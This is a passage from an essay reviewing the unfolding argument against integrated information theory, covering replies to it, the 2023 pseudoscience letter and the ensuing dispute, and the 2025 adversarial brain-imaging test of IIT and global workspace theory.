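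The paradox requires unfolding to preserve beliefs, but the mathematics guarantees only that it preserves behaviour. Someone who thinks that beliefs depend on how a brain is organised inside could deny that the unfolded person believes anything. Defenders of IIT can also deny that certainty about one's experience is just a functional state. Hendren (2026), in *The consciousness-first commitment of integrated information theory*, says that experience exists immediately and irrefutably, and that everything posited beyond it is an inference made within experience. Michel had anticipated an appeal to direct acquaintance with experience and answered that the zombie would be just as sure that it had such acquaintance.

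### Simulated brains

A smaller group of replies attacks P2, the claim that every recurrent system has a feed-forward equivalent. Usher had disputed it in an earlier paper. Kent and Wittmann (2021), in *Time consciousness*, think the controversy arises because the argument treats time as discrete. In the argument, the system receives an input at one moment and gives an output at a later one, and unfolding changes only how the layers in between are arranged. If experience is continuous in time, matching inputs and outputs at separate moments may leave out something important.

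Herzog and colleagues give a version of the argument that does not need P2. In this version, a computer simulation of a person's brain controls the robot, instead of an unfolded network. Such simulations normally run on serial computers, which carry out one step at a time, so the physical causal structure is nothing like a brain's. The robot would still pass every test of consciousness that the person passes. Usher and colleagues concede that this premise is somewhat less controversial than P2.

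Usher and colleagues respond by comparing the robot with a thought experiment that the philosopher Ned Block published in 1978. In it, the population of China simulates a brain, with each person acting as a neuron and communicating by telephone. Most people doubt that this arrangement would taste chocolate ice cream, and Block used the doubt against functionalism. Usher and colleagues say that since Block's argument did not settle the matter, it would be surprising if a similar simulation settled it the other way. But Block relies on an intuition that the simulation feels nothing, whereas Herzog and colleagues rely on the claim that no test could show whether it feels anything, which could be true even if Block's intuition is right.

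### The look-up table

Usher and colleagues mainly object that the unfolding argument proves too much. They distinguish a system's behaviour from the algorithm that produces it and the physical structure that runs the algorithm. Doerig and colleagues argue that behaviour does not determine the structure, and Usher and colleagues reply that it does not determine the algorithm either. For instance, a program could add any number n to x and then subtract it again before computing f(x), so infinitely many procedures compute the same function. There are also many algorithms for sorting a list.

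Their most vivid example is a robot from a 1981 paper by Block, now known as Blockhead. It looks up its answers in an enormous table of everything people might say to it, along with sensible replies. For conversations of limited length it could match a person exactly, but it doesn't infer anything, search its memory or weigh its goals. Most functionalists agree that Blockhead is not intelligent, because for them mental states depend on the processing behind the behaviour. Yet no behavioural test can distinguish it from the person it imitates. If drawing such a distinction makes a theory unscientific, functional theories are as unscientific as IIT.

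Kleiner had already made the point about global workspace theory, and Herzog and colleagues answered it. They say that if one defines the workspace functionally, the look-up table realises a workspace too. They add that there is no theorem showing that every system with a workspace has a behavioural twin without one, as there is for feedback. They accept that Kleiner's argument works against theories that identify consciousness with a particular non-functional process.

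Usher and colleagues find this answer ambiguous, and they seem to be right. A workspace makes one piece of information available to many processes at once. A table that maps the conversation so far directly to the next reply has no such processes. One can still say the table has a workspace because it behaves as if it did, but then "workspace" describes behaviour, and the theory becomes a form of behaviourism. Herzog and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

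It is less clear that the charge rescues IIT. Usher and colleagues think it absurd to put functional theories outside science, so they reject the reasoning that leads there. Kleiner and Hoel accept that most theories are in trouble and conclude that the methods of testing have to change. Usher and colleagues point out that cognitive scientists do make progress in identifying algorithms by using more than inputs and outputs. Anyone who opened up Blockhead would find its lookup table. But opening up the feed-forward robot would reveal only its wiring, which nobody disputes, and would leave open whether that wiring matters to experience.

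### Testing on humans first

Usher and colleagues would limit the systems on which researchers test theories, but leave the choice of methods open. They think theories should be built and tested on humans, using behavioural, neural and first-person evidence together. What a theory implies about unfolded robots would not count against it at this stage. For other kinds of system, researchers could follow a "humility principle" and say nothing yet about beings very different from us, or they could extrapolate by analogy. They might one day test such extrapolations by implanting structures modelled on other systems into human brains.

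In 2002, Block gave a reason for humility using the example of a robot called Commander Data, which works like a human but is made of different materials. The way it works suggests that it is conscious, but it might not be, given its different materials, and Block saw no rational way to decide. Usher and colleagues point out that functional theories face this difficulty as much as causal structure theories do.

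Kleiner and Hoel had considered and rejected restricting tests to humans. They argue that this would rule out the behaviour of every other creature as evidence, although researchers routinely study consciousness in animals, including octopuses and their relatives, whose nervous systems are very unlike ours. The humility principle is milder, since it covers creatures "relevantly and substantially similar to us" and only delays judgement on the rest. It is still a problem for IIT, because the theory's defenders already use it to draw conclusions about logic gates and digital computers.

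Kleiner and Hoel also object that substitutions may exist within human brains, especially once experimenters can intervene with magnetic pulses. Two brain states could then produce the same report while a theory assigned them different experiences, and the theory could not be defended by appealing to the similarity between humans. They call this probable but give no actual case. If someone found one, researchers who tested a theory only on humans would face the same choice between its prediction and the person's report.

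## The 2023 pseudoscience letter and the dispute since

Until 2023, the argument about feed-forward twins mostly concerned specialists. In September of that year, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience and cited the unfolding argument in support.

The signatories were reacting to an experiment and its press coverage. The Cogitate Consortium, which brought together supporters of IIT, supporters of global workspace theory and neutral researchers, had tested the two theories against each other and presented first results in New York in June 2023. The results were mixed, but some researchers thought IIT was getting the credit. According to the Swedish magazine Forskning & Framsteg, Megan Peters complained that most reports mentioned only two of the dozens of existing theories, and Peters's former mentor, the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, began drafting a protest. Lau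 had also reviewed the consortium's paper for *Nature*. The New York Times (2025) reports that Lau doubted the project tested the theories meaningfully, because it had not specified carefully enough where in the brain each prediction applied.

Much of the letter concerns publicity. The signatories object that journalists heard about the results before other scientists could read them, and that the experiment tested only "idiosyncratic predictions" with little logical connection to IIT's core ideas. They also find it unacceptable that the theory implies an inactive grid of logic gates could be conscious, possibly more so than a human, as could early fetuses and lab-grown clumps of brain tissue. They worry that public belief in IIT could affect the care of coma patients and debates about abortion, animal testing and AI.

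The charge of pseudoscience depends mainly on testability, since a theory can have strange implications and too much publicity and still be scientific. The signatories say the label should apply until the theory "as a whole" is testable. At that point they cite, but don't explain, the 2019 paper on the unfolding argument and a 2023 paper by Hanson and Walker on the ties that can leave Φ without a unique value.

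In *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* (2023), Lau told Scientific American that he defined pseudoscience differently, as something with little scientific support that "masquerades" as well established. By this standard, even a testable theory could be pseudoscience if its supporters oversold it, and the unfolding argument would be irrelevant.

### Hoel's objection

Erik Hoel had proved with Kleiner that the problem behind the unfolding argument affects nearly every theory of consciousness. Yet the day after the letter appeared, he rejected it in *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"* (2023), published on The Intrinsic Perspective. He did his doctorate with Tononi but no longer works on IIT, and he had just published a book that discusses the theory's failures.

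Hoel went through the letter point by point, starting with the five news articles that it cites as misinformation. All five described the results as ambiguous, and none called IIT "dominant" or "well-established". Two called it "leading", but they said the same of global workspace theory. Hoel seems to be right about the articles. The letter also makes a separate complaint that IIT's own supporters oversell it, which the signatories later backed with quotations, including one that calls the theory "a gigantic step" towards solving the mind-body problem.

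Hoel replies that ties in Φ arise only in perfectly symmetric systems, which do not exist in nature. This may not remove the difficulty. If two candidate values are tied in a symmetric circuit, a tiny physical asymmetry determines which one applies, so the amount of consciousness could jump because of a difference that hardly affects anything else.

Hoel accepts that the unfolding argument raises a substantial problem but argues that other theories share it, telling the critics that "IIT's problems are your problems". In Hoel's view, IIT is just an easier target because it is precise enough to give an answer for any system. If someone stated exactly what counts as a global workspace, Hoel argues, someone else could design an absurd device that met the conditions, such as an enormous mechanical bulletin board.

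This is a good reply to anyone who uses the unfolding argument to single out IIT. But it does not show that IIT is testable, and a hostile reader could conclude that the whole field has failed to become a science. Hoel fears this, and warns of a "consciousness winter" in which the subject becomes disreputable again, as it was for most of the twentieth century.

Others objected to the label for similar reasons. David Chalmers, in a post that ScienceAlert reproduces, compared it to "dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute". Liad Mudrik, who co-led the experiment, told Scientific American that the team had tested IIT and falsified one of its predictions.

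### Two standards for a scientific theory

The signatories published a fuller case in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025, titled *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). Its contributing authors include Doerig, Schurger and Herzog from the 2019 paper, as well as Hanson and Michel, but not Sara Walker. The 2025 paper cites Herzog, Schurger and Doerig's later defence of the unfolding argument, but not the original argument.

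Klincewicz and colleagues accept that a scientific theory may make some predictions that nobody can test yet, but they require its core claims to be testable at least in principle. They define pseudoscience as unscientific claims falsely presented as scientific. The obvious test of IIT would be to measure Φ in humans. This would require working out how every component of the brain constrains its past and future states, at every scale from the quantum level to whole regions and from nanoseconds to days. They conclude that computing Φ for a brain is impossible in principle.

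The size of a calculation is a weak reason for saying "in principle". Physicists cannot solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for large molecules either, but they have approximations whose accuracy they can check. IIT has nothing comparable for brains, though this could change. Hanson and Walker's tollbooths present a deeper problem. The software computes Φ exactly for them, but an experimenter still has no independent sign of experience to compare it with. Klincewicz and colleagues come closest to this point when they discuss idle logic gates. They argue that calling such a system conscious, when its consciousness has no observable consequences, is no different from saying it has a soul.

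Barrett and colleagues think critics exaggerate what IIT implies about such grids. On their reading, which is less extravagant but no easier to check, an inactive grid would have one experience of empty space when someone first assembled it, and no others while it stayed inactive.

The 2025 paper also differs from the 2019 paper on recurrent processing theory. Doerig and colleagues had used it as their second example of a theory that is either false or outside science. Klincewicz and colleagues, who call it "local recurrence theory", list it among the theories that make clear predictions and say that several experiments have validated one of its predictions. The two verdicts are compatible if the theory is only about human brains, where feedback can be a reliable sign of consciousness even if it is not one in robots. But a version of IIT with the same restriction would also pass, and Klincewicz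 and colleagues, whose target is the claim that Φ measures consciousness in everything, allow that a weaker version without the axioms might pass too.

They therefore set aside the magnetic-pulse experiments on sleep and anaesthesia. They argue that almost any sensible measure of complexity would distinguish these states from wakefulness, and that other theories predict this too. Comparing wakefulness with coma also confuses being conscious with everything else that a waking brain does. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, from Tononi's group, reply in a 2025 research proposal, *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, that IIT alone predicted the need for a balance between integration and variety before experimenters found it. An advance prediction deserves credit and suggests that IIT is a fruitful source of ideas. But the result supports the claim that this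 balance matters in human brains, which is much weaker than the claim that experience is identical to a cause-effect structure.

Tononi's group replied to the signatories in the same journal, in a paper subtitled "A clash of two paradigms". The New York Times quotes the group as writing that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact" and that the new article added "a philosophy-of-science veneer". The research proposal by Marshall and colleagues gives a clearer account of what the group expects from a theory of consciousness. Such a theory should explain known facts, make testable predictions, and support inferences about cases that nobody can observe directly, such as infants, octopuses and machines. Confidence in those inferences depends on how well the theory has done in healthy adult humans.

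The two sides therefore disagree about whether a theory's success in humans can support its claims about everything else. Scientists often accept untested implications of a theory that has succeeded elsewhere. They have less reason to do so when a rival theory explains the same evidence without those implications, and a functional theory could do this for most of the human evidence so far. In a third article in the exchange, *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) critically assess the charge of pseudoscience and look for lessons for the field. Seth, who does not advocate IIT, had already rejected the label in 2023, saying that IIT's core claims are harder to test because the theory is more ambitious.

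### The adversarial test

The experiment behind the dispute appeared in *Nature* in April 2025. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports data from 256 people, of whom 120 had functional MRI scans, 102 had magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields, and 34 were patients with electrodes inside the skull. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as passing or failing. Neutral teams collected and analysed the data, developing the analysis on a third of the sample and testing it on the rest.

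The participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, which stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The images were easy to see, so a faint experience could not explain a missing signal. Participants watched for a few specified targets, such as a particular face. The targets were faces and objects in some blocks and letters and symbols in others, which allowed the researchers to separate brain activity due to seeing an image from activity due to the task.

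| Question | IIT's prediction | Workspace theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what the person sees? | Best at the back of the cortex, with nothing gained by adding the prefrontal cortex | In the prefrontal cortex too | Both regions revealed the category; orientation was consistent at the back but mostly absent in the prefrontal cortex |
| How does the brain maintain the content? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | Brief prefrontal bursts when the image appears and disappears | Some areas at the back stayed active for as long as the image; the burst at its disappearance was generally missing |
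| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the experience lasts | Specialised visual areas and the prefrontal cortex | No lasting synchrony at the back; some between frontal and early visual areas |

In the electrode recordings, a classifier using activity at the back of the brain distinguished faces from objects with over 95 percent accuracy for roughly as long as the image lasted. It was about 70 percent accurate using activity in the prefrontal cortex, and for only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. The researchers had agreed not to treat the first prediction as critical for IIT, although these results appear to favor the theory. IIT concerns the information a system has for itself, whereas a classifier measures what an outside observer can extract.

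The missing synchrony was more damaging to IIT. Ferrante and colleagues say it contradicts the theory's claim that connections within the network specify the experience. The missing burst was a problem for workspace theory, and *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that insensitive instruments cannot explain it, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the image appeared.

IIT's critics would not have been satisfied even if the experiment had confirmed all of the theory's predictions. IIT's core claim is that experience is identical to the cause-effect structure of whatever system has the highest φ_s. To derive a prediction about the back of the brain from this claim, one has to assume that the region contains that system. IIT's supporters base the assumption on theory and anatomy, not on a calculation of φ_s. Barrett and colleagues point out that the experiment did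 not use even a proxy for integrated information. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly, and that theorists could respond to bad results by changing the proposed brain region and keeping the core. They add that other theories share some of the predictions. Joel Snyder, a lead author on the 2025 critique, made the same complaint to The New York Times.

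Hoel's reply applies here too, because the test did not address the core of workspace theory either. But the unfolding argument adds a difficulty for IIT that better brain recordings would not remove. Even if experimenters proved that human experience depends on the back of the cortex, the finding would fit both IIT and functional theories. A functional theorist could say that this region matters because of what it does, while IIT's supporters could say that it matters because of how its neurons affect one another.

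More experiments of this kind are under way. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the two theories in mice and non-human primates. Tononi and Koch are among the collaborators.

### The unfolding argument in recent papers

Tononi's group still presents the mismatch between behaviour and Φ as one of the theory's results. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, cites Hanson and Walker's circuits as one demonstration of it. Albantakis objects that the unfolding argument excludes first-person experience as a way to validate healthy adults' reports, and that the replacement system's reports would lack this validation. But this objection works only if there is some reason to think that the replacement lacks experience. If the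 reason comes from IIT, the objection is circular. If the reason is only that nobody else can observe the replacement's experience, the same is true of every person.

Albantakis also argues that any complete theory of consciousness will count some very simple system as conscious. Supporters of workspace theory usually resist calling tiny workspaces conscious, but Albantakis considers it unscientific to add a minimum size or require living tissue merely to avoid that conclusion. This fairly answers the letter's ridicule of logic gates, but it doesn't address whether the theory can be tested. Albantakis describes the unfolding argument as still debated.

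Marshall and colleagues give a larger example like the tollbooths. They compare a system of four units with a simple 117-unit computer that simulates it exactly, taking eight steps for each step of the original. The four units form one conscious system with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has φ_s = 0 and splits into 24 small systems, each with a Φ of 6 or less. A second four-unit system has a very different Φ-structure from the first, but the computer's Φ-structure hardly changes when it simulates the second instead. They conclude that the functions a conventional computer performs do not make it conscious, but leave open whether other kinds of hardware could be conscious.

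A critic would see this as another pair of systems for which no behavioural test could prove IIT wrong. Marshall and colleagues would answer that the conclusion about the computer is inferred from a theory that researchers test in humans. Yet they say that the existing shortcuts for estimating integrated information cannot reliably test the theory, because nobody has systematically checked them against the exact values. They propose checking the shortcuts on small networks first, then extrapolating to larger ones.

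In their 2026 assessment, Barrett and colleagues raise a problem more basic than the unfolding argument, which they do not discuss. IIT's formulas require the probability of each possible next state, given only the present state. In most practical descriptions of a brain, the next state also depends on earlier ones, so the present state does not fix a unique probability and Φ has no definite value. This is a worse obstacle than the one Klincewicz and colleagues describe, because a faster computer would not help. It also affects the defence that researchers should test IIT on humans first, because the theory makes exact predictions only for toy systems, where nobody can independently check for experience. Barrett and colleagues suggest rewriting the formulas to use only the system's current state, which would be a major change to the theory.

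Outside the specialist debate, *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* (2025) presents the unfolding argument as a significant criticism of IIT that exposes a problem with testing the theory.

One planned experiment comes closer to testing IIT's distinctive claims. According to the theory, a silent neuron contributes to experience as long as it could fire, so disabling it should change the experience. The INTREPID consortium wants to compare silent neurons with disabled ones. Barrett and colleagues say that success would be an empirical test of a core claim, but they caution that real neurons are never completely silent. A further difficulty resembles the unfolding argument. If disabling silent neurons changes nothing about the activity in the rest of the brain, the person's report should stay the same too. If the report does change, some activity must also have changed,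 and that change could explain the difference under a functional theory.
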